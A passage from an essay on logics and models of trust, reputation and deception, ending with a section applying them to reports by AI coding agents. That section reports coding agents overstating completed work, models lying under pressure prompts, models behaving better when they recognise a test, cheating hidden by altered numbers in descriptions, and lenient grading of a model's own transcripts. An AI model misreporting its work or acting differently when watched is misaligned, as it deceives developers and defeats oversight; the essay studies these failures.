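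Noor and Yang give the example of a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. Suppose h thinks it 50% likely that the sibling is in need. A sibling who often texts would send such a message with probability 0.6 if in need and 0.2 if not. For a sibling who hardly ever texts, the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.002. The ratio is three to one in both cases, so a completely trusting h would be 75% confident that the sibling needs help. But if h allows a 5% chance that a scammer controls the number and would certainly send the message, h's confidence is 72% with the first sibling and only 52% with the second, because a request from someone who hardly ever texts is much better explained by a scam.

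Noor and Yang first prove that complete trust, with ordinary Bayesian updating, is equivalent to five conditions on h's choices, one of which is Homogeneity. Another says that if h would prefer one option to another under each of two descriptions of the source, h must still prefer it when a lottery decides which description applies. They then drop Homogeneity and keep the other four. The result is that h must update by Bayes' rule on a mixture:

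τ × (the source as described) + (1 − τ) × (an alternative)

Here τ is h's initial trust, a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and the alternative is another account of how the signals arise. The signal also changes h's trust in the description, which rises if the signal was more likely under the description than under the alternative and falls if it was less likely. If the description is that the source is truthful, the alternative is that it always lies, and τ = 0.8, the formula gives the 0.31 calculated above.

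As alternatives to a truthful source, Noor and Yang consider both a constant liar and a strategic sender, who always sends the signal that favours what it wants h to believe. If s, when not truthful, would make the surprising claim whether or not the claim is true, the claim's probability becomes 0.36 and the probability that s is truthful becomes 0.29. The first probability is higher because a strategic sender is sometimes right by accident.

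This is a strong argument against treating distrust as a departure from rational updating. But the theorem shows only that some τ and some alternative exist, not that h's choices of them are sensible. It also requires both to stay fixed while the description varies. Noor and Yang point out that they may not stay fixed if a strategic source changes its behaviour to suit the description it gives, or if the description affects how credible the source seems.

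Limited trust can also look like confirmation bias. If h underestimates a source's accuracy, h will blame the source for reports that contradict a confident opinion. In the example of the truthful source and the constant liar, suppose h is 90% sure of a claim and s is in fact truthful. A "yes" raises h's confidence to 97%, while a "no" lowers it only to 69%. If the claim is true 90% of the time, as h expects, h's confidence rises to about 94% on average. With complete trust, the average would stay at 90%.

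### What the logics and the calculation can each express

The calculation can represent a report that changes h's confidence without convincing h. After hearing the surprising claim, h still thinks the claim is probably false, but is much less sure of that than before. BIT represents only that h does not believe the claim and therefore does not trust s on it. Unlike the rules of Rodenhäuser and of Lorini and colleagues, the calculation also gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in, as long as the sources' types stay fixed and each source speaks independently.

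Probabilities can also settle the question that Yasser and Ismail leave open. Suppose h thinks s is equally likely to be a good source, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. If h learns that one of s's reports was right and another was wrong, the probability that s is a good source falls from 50% to 26%. But if a poor source would be right only 10% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. The answer depends on how often h assumes a poor source is right, so a logic without numbers cannot derive it.

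The modal logics can represent what h's trust consists of. In the calculation, "truthful" means that s says only what is true, which is validity, and 0.31 does not indicate whether the danger is a lie or a mistake. Demolombe's definitions distinguish the two, and they let h reason about a source's sincerity without an estimate of how often it lies. A traveller who has just met s has no obvious basis for choosing 0.8 over 0.6.

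The logics can also express what one person believes about another's beliefs. A test of s's honesty depends on whether s believes that h already knows the answer, and on whether h is right about what s believes. A probabilistic model can include these beliefs, but only if one adds further possibilities and gives each a probability. The four-cell table does not represent these beliefs, so in that model a liar who recognises the test still fails it.

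## Reputation when the witnesses may lie

A traveller h who has just arrived has no record of the bridge keeper s and may be unable to test s with questions. The traveller can still ask the villagers whether s is honest. But a villager can lie about s as easily as s can lie about the bridge, so h must also decide which villagers to believe. Some logicians have approached this problem by defining reputation. Other researchers have simulated groups whose members gossip about one another's honesty.

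### Trust with a goal

One logical account starts from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's definition of trust, which has the same four parts as Lorini and Demolombe's. In this definition, h trusts s when h has a goal and believes that s has the capability to perform an action, the power to achieve the goal by performing it, and the intention to perform it.

A customer who trusts a seller s to send a product wants the product and believes that s can send it, that it will arrive if sent, and that s intends to send it. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues translate this into modal logic in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* (2008), and four of them developed the logic further in 2010. In their version, s is capable of an action if it is possible for s to perform it, has the power to achieve the goal if the goal is true after every way of performing the action, and intends the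 action if s prefers to perform it now.

In the river example, the action can be "saying what s believes about the bridge". Then h's belief in s's intention covers sincerity, and h's belief in s's power covers competence, because a sincere answer helps h only if s is right.

Leturc and Bonnet object that h would need the goal of believing that the bridge is closed. Herzig and colleagues can avoid this objection because their language can express the goal of finding out whether the bridge is open. They write it as a preference for futures in which h either believes that it is open or believes that it is not. But a successful lie also produces such a future, so if sources may lie, the goal should be a *true* belief about the bridge.

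### Trust now and trust as a disposition

The definition so far describes *occurrent* trust, which concerns an action here and now. If h has no plans to cross the river, h has no such goal and so no occurrent trust in s, even if h would happily rely on s tomorrow. Herzig and colleagues therefore add *dispositional* trust. Here h needs only a potential goal, one that h does not rule out having some day. The three beliefs become conditional and cover the future as well as the present. At the river they might be:

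- Whenever s has looked at the bridge, s is able to give an opinion on it.
- Whenever s had a clear view, s's opinion will give h a true belief.
- Whenever s has nothing to gain by misleading h, s will intend to say what s believes.

Dispositional trust becomes occurrent once h has the goal and believes that all three conditions hold now. This follows because h's beliefs about all times from now on include the present, and belief is closed under consequence, so h can combine each conditional with the belief that its condition holds.

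The modeller must supply the conditions from outside the logic. Herzig and colleagues point out that their definition does not require h to think the conditions could ever hold together, so h could count as trusting a notorious liar to be honest in circumstances that h is sure will never arise. Demolombe's definitions had the same problem with vacuous trust, and Herzig and colleagues offer an optional clause to exclude it.

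### A reputation that nobody believes

Reputation has the same four parts as dispositional trust, but a group replaces h. The bridge keeper s has a reputation among the villagers for honest reports if the villagers have a potential goal that such reports serve, and if they hold as a group that s is capable of giving them, has the power to achieve the goal by giving them, and will intend to give them when the conditions are right. The goal requirement excludes irrelevant habits. Herzig and colleagues think it odd to say that someone has a reputation for drinking coffee after lunch unless this matters to the group.

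Here, a group believes φ when its members publicly accept φ. If the villagers believe as a group that s is honest, each of them believes that the group believes this, but possibly none of them privately believes that s is honest. Suppose s is the landlord's son and every villager has caught him lying, but they all call him honest in public because they rent their houses from his father. Then s has a reputation for honesty even though no villager privately thinks he is honest.

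Herzig and colleagues deliberately allow a group to give someone a reputation that its members don't believe. They reject the standard notion of common belief because it would make every member believe whatever the reputation says, which they consider much too strong. As a result, h learns little about s from the reputation alone. Even if h is right that s has a good reputation in the village, h may be wrong to rely on him. To get from the reputation to trust, h needs a further assumption, and Herzig and colleagues leave that step to future work. A rule like Liau's transferability axiom, applied to groups, would make h trust s even when the villagers only pretend to.

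### What h thinks and what people say

A second approach separates *image*, what h thinks of s, from *reputation*, what h believes people say about s. *Probabilistic Dynamic Belief Logic for Image and Reputation* (Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and Dellunde, 2008) takes the distinction from a theory by Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci. In its logic, Sφ means that everyone has said φ to somebody. The model includes a list of the sentences people have communicated, so, unlike in BIT, nobody counts as having said something just because it follows from what they said.

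Let φ be an evaluation of s, such as "s's reports are true 90% of the time". Then h's image of s is B_h φ, and s's reputation, as h sees it, is B_h Sφ. The two can differ, since h can consistently believe that s's reports are true 30% of the time and that everyone puts the figure at 90%.

If h believes Sφ → φ for every φ, meaning that whatever everyone says is true, then B_h φ follows from B_h Sφ, and every reputation becomes an image. In the example, h would have to believe both 30% and 90%, which axiom D does not allow.

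For a single claim, though, this assumption is weaker than it looks. If h believes that at least one of the villagers is valid on φ, and they have all said φ, h can infer φ even if the rest are liars. But Pinyol and colleagues define "everyone" to cover every agent in the model, including s, so s cannot acquire a reputation for lying unless he calls himself a liar.

Pinyol (2011), in *Milking the Reputation Cow*, describes reputation more loosely, as h's belief that most people would report that the evaluation is circulating. He argues that Herzig and colleagues' group belief leaves out this circulation, though reputation requires communication. He also distinguishes a reputation from a shared image. If h knows that t and u each think s is dishonest, h can name who holds that opinion, whereas with a reputation h knows only that "people say so".

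This anonymity helps liars. Saying "I think s is a crook" commits the speaker to a claim that others can hold against them if it proves false, but saying "they say s is a crook" does not. Pinyol concludes that reputations circulate more freely than images but are also easy to falsify. Because the informants are anonymous, h also cannot check each link in the chain.

Reputation can still be useful. Pinyol describes a simulated market with 25 buyers and 100 sellers, in which sellers leave when their stock runs out, so buyers must keep finding new ones. In one version buyers exchange only images, and in the other they exchange reputations as well. When good sellers were scarce and nobody cheated, buyers who exchanged both got better products. When half the buyers gave false answers, most of this advantage disappeared, although later simulations of the same market found some benefit with up to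 about 60% cheaters. The result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers share an image only when they are very sure of it, for fear of retaliation, but share reputations freely. Much more information therefore circulates in the second version, and Pinyol attributes the advantage to this.

Pinyol's later logic combines image and reputation by a weighted average. If h's image of s gives a 30% chance that s is right, s's reputation gives 90%, and h weights image three times as heavily, h believes the chance is 45%. The weights can differ by subject, so a buyer might rely on reputation for the quality of a product and on experience for its delivery time. But the rule requires both an image and a reputation, so it gives no result for a traveller who has formed no opinion of s.

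### Counting truths and lies

None of these logics specifies how h should weigh one witness's word, but Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) give a rule in *A Reputation Game Simulation*. Their simulated agents talk to each other only about how honest some agent is. Each agent is honest with a fixed frequency and tries to maximize its reputation. Honesty here means sincerity, so an honest witness says what it believes but can still be misinformed.

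For every agent, h keeps a count μ of honest statements and a count λ of lies. The agent's reputation with h is:

(μ + 1) / (μ + λ + 2)

A stranger has counts of zero and a reputation of 0.5. If witness t starts as a stranger and makes three statements that h is sure are honest, t's reputation rises to 0.67, then 0.75, then 0.80. If h is sure that t's next statement is a lie, t's reputation falls back to 0.67.

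Usually h is not sure, and must estimate the chance that a message is honest. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, give the formula in a compact form, where x is the speaker's current reputation:

1 / (1 + R(1/x − 1))

R is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the message were a lie than if it were honest. It is higher for messages that surprise h. Liars in the game "blush" 10% of the time and honest speakers never do, so a blush makes R infinite and the chance of honesty zero. If a speaker says something about itself that is worse than h already thought, h treats this as a confession and sets R to zero.

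h then updates both reputations. To the extent that the message is credible, h adds its content to the counts for its subject and one honest statement to the speaker's. To the extent that it is not, h ignores the content and adds one lie to the speaker's count.

Suppose witness t has a record of three honest statements and one lie, and h knows nothing about s. Now t says that s has told four lies and no truths.

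| What h notices | Chance that t is honest | New reputation of s | New reputation of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that favours either explanation (R = 1) | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| The message is surprising (R = 4) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| t blushes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the chance that t is honest equals t's reputation, so t's reputation stays the same. In the second, t's accusation still lowers s's reputation, although h thinks it is probably a lie. Each figure is an average over the two possibilities, that t is honest and that t is lying. The agents have limited memories and compress each result into a single pair of counts, which changes the figures slightly.

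### How liars gain a good name

Enßlin and colleagues ran the game a hundred times for each of several strategies. The group had three members: one honest 97% of the time, one honest 80% of the time, and a liar. The liar's results depended on how it lied:

| The liar's strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Lies often, but sometimes tells the truth | Average reputation of about 0.2 |
| Always lies | About 0.4, and occasionally above 0.95 |
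| Always lies, and flatters the agents with the worst reputations | The highest average of all the strategies |
| Always lies, and praises itself to the agent with the best reputation | About 0.4 on average, but most often above 0.95 |
| Always lies, attacks its enemies and never blushes | About 0.45, while the others' reputations fall |

Occasional honesty hurt the liar because it led to confessions, which an agent that always lies never makes. In one run, the liar twice admitted its dishonesty to another agent, who repeated the news until the liar's reputation could not recover.

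The most honest agent often had a poor reputation. With the ordinary liar in the group, its reputation averaged about 0.65, and in many cases it was close to 0.3. Liars in this game find out what the hearer already believes and distort it only slightly, so their messages don't surprise the hearer. An honest agent says what it thinks, even if this contradicts the group, and so looks like a liar. Enßlin and colleagues compare this to Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

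Treating surprise as a sign of lying can also fail when a liar repeats extreme claims, because the agents judge how surprising a message is by comparing it with the last ten. In one test, a propagandist kept claiming to have told a thousand truths and no lies. Two sceptical agents trusted it even less at first. But after five rounds, extreme claims had become normal to them, and the propagandist's reputation rose for a while, most of all with the agent that had been most sceptical. Comparing notes with honest agents gave some protection, as did a more sophisticated check that compares each message with what the speaker seems to believe and with the lies it usually tells.

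In the 2026 follow-up, Kainz and colleagues placed one propagandist, who never told the truth, in a network of 50 agents. When agents kept returning to familiar topics, the propagandist promoted itself successfully, and opinions became volatile and polarised. When they chose topics at random, its influence collapsed in every type of network tested and opinions broadly matched reality, without the agents needing to get better at detecting lies. This is encouraging for a community but less useful to the traveller, who needs to know about one particular bridge keeper and cannot switch to another topic.

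These results come from deliberately simple models. Enßlin and colleagues chose the strategies ad hoc and regard their numerical results as possible scenarios rather than proof. The ranking of the strategies also changed with group size. With four or five agents, the agent that attacked its enemies had the highest average reputation.

### Collusion and false accusations

Suppose that s has arranged for three villagers to vouch for him. In the logic of Herzig and colleagues, if the whole village publicly goes along with this, s has a good reputation. In Pinyol's terms, h is right that people speak well of s. Neither approach treats the resulting reputation as false, so h has to find the fault in the step from reputation to trust.

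The counting rule makes collusion effective because it treats each message as separate evidence. Suppose h gives each of the three villagers an even chance of being honest, and each says that s has told ten truths and no lies. If we leave out surprise and the compression of memories, s's reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If h knew that either all three were honest or all three were lying, it would rise only to 0.73. The agents in the game cannot make this correction, and they don't even notice when a message repeats something they said themselves.

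Liars in the game also help each other without agreeing to. Each agent treats those who praise it as friends, and when it lies, it praises friends and disparages enemies. Liars therefore tend to praise one another. When Enßlin and colleagues added one or two more mostly dishonest agents, the liars' reputations rose and fell together. The extra lies also caused more confusion, which made each lie harder to detect.

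The agents in the game are also vulnerable to false accusations. Suppose s and t call each other liars. In Liu and Wang's logic of agent types, h could conclude that exactly one of them is a liar and keep both possibilities open until further evidence showed which. The agents in the game store a separate pair of counts for each person, so they cannot record that only one of the two is honest. If h lowers s's reputation because of what t said and later catches t lying, t's reputation falls, but h has no way to undo the damage to s. Enßlin and colleagues note that people can repair such damage to some degree, and suggest giving the agents the same ability.

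### Spending a good name

A patient deceiver builds a reputation to exploit it once. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) describes a version in which each person has either a clear or a stigmatised record. Some people are honest by nature. The others may cooperate while young to enter old age with a clear record, and then cheat because they have no further dealings to protect.

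The counting rule handles this badly because it assumes that honesty is a fixed frequency. If h is sure that s has told 50 truths and no lies, s has a reputation of 0.98. When s finally lies, the formula gives even a surprising message (R = 4) a 93% chance of being honest. If h catches the lie, s's reputation falls only to 0.96, and it would take 50 such lies to bring it to 0.5. Giving recent statements more weight would help only after the first lie, and s may need to lie only once.

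Dispositional trust can represent the danger in advance, because h's belief about what s intends can depend on a condition. The villagers may be right that s is honest as long as he has his post to lose. If h hears only that s is honest, h won't know to doubt him on the day before he retires. So h should ask the villagers what s stands to lose by lying, as well as whether he has lied before. What s stands to lose may be easier to check than his character, since a villager who would lie about whether s is honest may have no reason to lie about when he retires.

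## Applying the logics to reports from AI systems

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, then reports what it has done. Suppose that the source s is a coding agent, and that the hearer h is a developer who asked it to repair a program. s reports "all tests passed". h can reason much as the traveller did at the bridge, but needs an extra step, because h mainly wants to know whether the program works:

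1. s told h that all tests passed.
2. If s told h that, then s believes it (sincerity).
3. If s believes it, then it is true (competence).
4. If all tests passed, then the program works.
5. So the program works.

The first premise is rarely in doubt, since h can read the report on the screen. The other three can all fail.

### Passing tests and finished work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared the claims in each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it established.

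To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 6% misreported the result of a check. This second collection includes only problems that users noticed, but among those, step 4 was a much more common weak point than the test results themselves.

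In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung the next time the user tried to start it.

Step 3 failed in a third case. An agent filtered a checking tool's output down to little more than the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found an error.

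Booth and Hunter's trust-sensitive revision suits the first two cases. If h trusts s on what the tests did but not on whether the work is finished, h can weaken "the tests passed and the work is done" to "the tests passed". But their partitions make trust symmetric, so h must trust s equally on "all tests passed" and "some tests failed". *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, gives a reason to treat the two differently. Nine of the final reports made claims that the record did not support, and all nine said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 reports, the true error rate for such reports could be above 10%, but the pattern resembles that of the ferry owner's brother, whose "closed" deserves less trust than his "open".

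The nine reports seem to include more than one kind of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol lacked evidence for its report that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, because the final file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 had evidence against its claim that its program was complete and validated, with all citations resolving, because a judge had reported one round earlier that no citations matched. To decide whether either agent lied, h would need to know what that agent believed.

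### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that separates lies from mistakes. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three stages:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
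2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions check whether related answers fit.
3. A second language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares them.

A model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its neutral answer, and it is inaccurate if its neutral answer differs from the truth. These comparisons correspond roughly to Demolombe's sincerity and competence.

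Among the models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. So h cannot infer a model's sincerity from its knowledge. The automated labels agreed with manual ones in 86% of 150 sampled examples. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels 84% of the time.

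MASK defines a lie more narrowly than a failure of sincerity. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues classify it as having no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. Sincerity in Demolombe's sense requires s to believe what it says. MASK requires only that s not believe something incompatible with its statement, which is close to the weaker condition that Pearce and Uridia use. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

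A true statement can also fail the test, like the bridge lie that the flood made true. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, tells its judge model to count such statements as lies.

Later MASK scores are hard to compare. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives around 45% for most of the models it covers, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. The *Preparedness Report* gives the share of honest answers among cases where the evaluators could identify what the model knew. Anthropic also counts evasions, because its score includes every response that does not contradict the model's belief. In the original study, no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 73%.

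Newer models do not always score higher on honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For example, the model was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) steered it that way. Its written reasoning described such claims as false but low-harm. In a separate audit, however, the model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

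This supports Demolombe's choice to define trust in sincerity for one proposition at a time. A model can become less honest about the moon landing and more honest about its own work, so a single honesty score does not establish step 2 for "all tests passed". A narrower measure, such as the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, is more useful to h. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this rate fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

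The kind of pressure also matters. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure prompt. The one closest to h's situation gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user a false story. A coding agent also has test results that h may not have seen, but usually nobody has asked it to misreport them.

Another source of pressure is a conflict of interest. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses a standard economic model in which an adviser knows a number and wants the hearer to act as if it were higher. In theory, such an adviser should be strategically vague. By default, the eight language models tested instead reported the true number plus their own bias. A hearer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, much as h can reverse the answers of a known liar. The stronger models could produce the vague messages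 when told how many categories to use, but vagueness would not have helped them in this experiment, so the results do not show what they would do where it helps.

### Whether a language model has beliefs

Sincerity links what s says to what s believes, so it is unclear how to apply it if a language model has no beliefs. Suppose s believes nothing about the tests. Then "if s told h that all tests passed, s believes it" is false whenever s makes the report, and "if s believes it, it is true" holds trivially. So s would be competent about the tests by Demolombe's definitions, but insincere every time it reported on them. It would still always be honest by Pearce and Uridia's weaker condition, because it never believes the opposite of what it says.

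Ren and colleagues argue that models do have beliefs in a meaningful sense. For example, a model that gives Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. They cite work showing that a model trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal representation of the board, and they find that larger models answer related questions more consistently. They acknowledge that it is still debated whether this is belief in the human sense. For their test, they define a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure to lie.

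This definition builds in some of the logic of belief. It counts inconsistent answers as no belief, which nearly makes axiom D true by definition. The follow-up questions also test a small part of axiom K, since they show whether the model's other answers fit the first.

Other researchers define belief differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses "default belief", which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. If the model then plays a character who denies that belief, the denial counts as a lie. This is questionable, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play for a similar reason. *Telling FIBS* (2026) concedes that it is generally difficult to say whether a model believes a claim, and accepts any one of several criteria. One is that the model did well in training on text it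 could have predicted only by absorbing the claim.

Asking a model how sure it is may not show whether it believes its report either. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures a model's belief, meaning how likely it rates its answer to be true, separately from its commitment to defending that answer. When three models followed instructions to give false answers, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12, while commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. Changing only the instructions on how to deliver the falsehood raised commitment in all nine comparisons but moved belief by at most 0.035. So a firm defence of "all tests passed" is weak evidence that s believes it.

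MASK's method is also hard to apply to a coding agent. It elicits beliefs by asking neutral questions, but a fresh copy of s has not seen the test results, so it has no beliefs about them. If h asks in the original conversation, s's earlier report may influence the answer. An admission after a challenge shows what s says when it looks again, which may differ from what it believed when it made the report. It is therefore easier to establish that a report went beyond the record than that it was a lie.

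### When the model recognises the test

h might avoid these questions by testing s and relying on its record. But a deceiver that recognises tests can defeat this method, and recent models do recognise many of them.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, an investigation of the model's internal states linked a concrete choice to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much, or in what direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

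In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs when the prompt did not mention a test, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single environment.

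We can use these numbers to see what good behaviour in a test proves. Suppose h thinks s is equally likely to be one of two kinds of agent. A steady agent takes shortcuts 7% of the time whatever the circumstances. A test-sensitive agent takes them 7% of the time when it knows about the test and 34% otherwise.

- If h announces the tests, both kinds behave alike, so the probability that s is steady stays at 50% however many tests s passes.
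- If h sets ten tasks without announcing a test, a steady agent avoids the shortcut in all ten with probability 0.48, and a test-sensitive one with probability 0.016. After ten clean runs, the probability that s is steady is about 97%.

The second calculation assumes that s believes the tasks are ordinary work. If a test-sensitive agent would recognise them as tests, the ten clean runs are no evidence that s behaves the same way in ordinary work.

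False reports can also corrupt the record. In a wider set of environments, peralice at first found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2. The model's descriptions of its solutions seemed fine, so peralice suspected that the few runs marked as cheating were grading errors. On closer inspection, the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered. An h who had relied on the descriptions would have recorded these runs as successes and trusted s more as a result.

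### Belief based on trusted data

Some logics do not need a speaker with beliefs. Jiang and Naumov, in *A Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, start from data variables, whose values can differ from one possible world to another. A thermometer reading is one example, and the text of a coding agent's report can be another. Each world in a model specifies which variables are trustworthy there. Whether anyone trusts them is a separate matter. The main operator is:

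B^T_X φ

The operator means that if one trusts the variables in the set T, the values of the variables in X inform the belief that φ. A formula with this operator is true at a world when φ is true in every world that has the same values for X and in which everything in T is trustworthy. The operator has no parameter for a particular hearer, so it applies to anyone who knows X and trusts T.

*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) adds an operator for making data public. [X]φ means that φ is true once everyone knows the values of X. The paper's example is a tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press's account in April 2013, reporting two explosions at the White House. Two minutes later the S&P 500 share index had fallen 0.95%, and one trader blamed programs that trade automatically on the news.

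Their model of the tweet has three worlds, which we can relabel for a coding agent's report, r:

| World | What happened | What r says | Is r trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | some tests failed | "some tests failed" | yes |
| w2 (actual) | some tests failed | "all tests passed" | no |
| w3 | all tests passed | "all tests passed" | yes |

If h trusts r, then before reading it h excludes w2 and considers w1 and w3 possible, so h has no opinion about the tests. Reading the report rules out w1 and leaves only w3, so h comes to believe, falsely, that all tests passed. In symbols, [r] B^r_∅ (all tests passed) is true at w2. The subscript is the empty set, ∅, because h needs no data beyond what is now public. If h reads the report without trusting it, h considers w2 and w3 possible and learns only what the report says.

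Anyone who has seen r before its release also considers w2 and w3 possible. In both worlds, people who trust r will come to believe that all tests passed when they read it. So someone who has seen r early can know in advance what effect it will have, as the hackers could with the tweet.

The main axioms are:

- **Truth**: B^∅_X φ → φ. A belief that depends on no trust is knowledge, so it is true.
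- **Trust**: B^T_X (B^T_Y φ → φ). Anyone who trusts T believes that whatever trust in T leads people to believe is true.
- **Negative introspection**: ¬B^T_X φ → B^∅_X ¬B^T_X φ. If X does not inform a belief, anyone who knows X can know this.
- **Monotonicity**: B^T_X φ → B^T'_X' φ, if T' includes T and X' includes X. More trust or more data never removes a belief.
- **Commutativity**: [Y] B^T_X φ ↔ B^T_(Y∪X) [Y]φ. Here Y∪X is X and Y combined. What X informs after Y becomes public is what X and Y together already inform about the situation after publication.

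If the operator applies to a statement, it also applies to that statement's logical consequences, as the belief operator in BIT does. In both papers, the full list of axioms yields exactly the formulas that are true in all the models.

Unlike the argument from sincerity, this approach lets h reason about the report without deciding whether s has beliefs. But it gives h no way to distinguish a lie from a misread test log or a hacked account, since r is untrustworthy in all three cases. The formal definition also allows any variable to be trustworthy in any world, so the modeller has to make sure that a trustworthy report matches the tests.

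Monotonicity is a problem when trusted data conflict. Suppose h trusts both the report and the test log, but the log records a failure and the report reads "all tests passed". No world has these values and makes both variables trustworthy, so h counts as believing everything, including contradictions. In KD45, axiom D rules this out. Jiang and colleagues accept that h must change what h trusts when such a conflict arises, but they leave how to do so outside the scope of their work.

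### Two copies of one model

h might ask a second copy of s to read the same test log, and find that it also says "all tests passed". Whether this should increase h's confidence depends on whether the second copy could have answered differently. Jiang and Naumov write X ▷ Y when the values of X determine the values of Y. Let r1 and r2 be the two reports, and suppose that identical copies reading the same log always give the same answer:

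1. The first report determines the second: r1 ▷ r2.
2. So the first report determines the pair: r1 ▷ {r1, r2}.
3. By another form of the monotonicity axiom, if X ▷ Y, then X informs every belief that Y informs.
4. So the first report alone informs every belief that the two reports inform together.

The second report therefore adds no information. By the same reasoning, if the log determines the report, h loses no information by reading the log instead.

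In practice, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can disagree. Suppose h thinks the tests are equally likely to have passed or failed. A copy always reports a pass correctly, but 10% of the time it reports a failure as a pass. The value of a second "passed" depends on how often the copies make the same mistake:

| If one copy is wrong, how often is the other wrong too? | Probability that the tests passed, after one report | After two reports |
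|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent) | 91% | 99% |
| 80% of the time | 91% | 93% |
| always | 91% | 91% |

Copies share the training that produced their weaknesses, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Counting the copies as two independent sources, as the additive policy does, makes h overconfident. Disagreement is still useful because it shows that at least one copy is wrong. A second copy can also help by rerunning the tests, which gives it evidence of its own, though it may misread the results in the same way.

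AI systems with different names may be the same source. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a user who consulted both would be asking one model twice.

A copy may also be a lenient reviewer. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling it that another Claude had produced them and sometimes that a different company's model had. It scored the same transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 better when told they were Claude's. That difference is much too small to explain a false "all tests passed", but it is a second reason a copy's approval may not be independent.

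### Trust that allows for failure

Pezlar also does without a speaker's beliefs, but requires trust to begin with a verification. To allow for failure, the logic defines Tφ, "φ is trusted", as "φ or ε", where ε stands for a failure such as an error message. Running the trusted program produces either a result that meets the specification or a failure, for which the developer can prepare a fallback. This definition rules out the optional principle that nobody trusts a contradiction. Trusting a contradiction means "contradiction or failure", which is equivalent to failure, so the principle would make failure impossible and trust in φ would guarantee φ.

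A coding agent that stops with an error message fits this account well, because the message triggers the fallback. A false "all tests passed" does not fit well, because it looks like a success and gives h no reason to use the fallback until someone runs the tests. The calculus assumes that a program's output shows whether it succeeded or failed, but h doubts this about s. Initial verification by testing can support trust in a fixed program, but h needs to trust a new report about new work, which s's earlier successes do not verify.

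### The trust-matrix experiment

In most of these logics, the modeller has to specify whom h trusts. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) describes a system that learns this instead. The system treats agents as possible worlds and learns what the paper calls a trust matrix, a table of numbers between 0 and 1 for how much each agent's position should count for each of the others.

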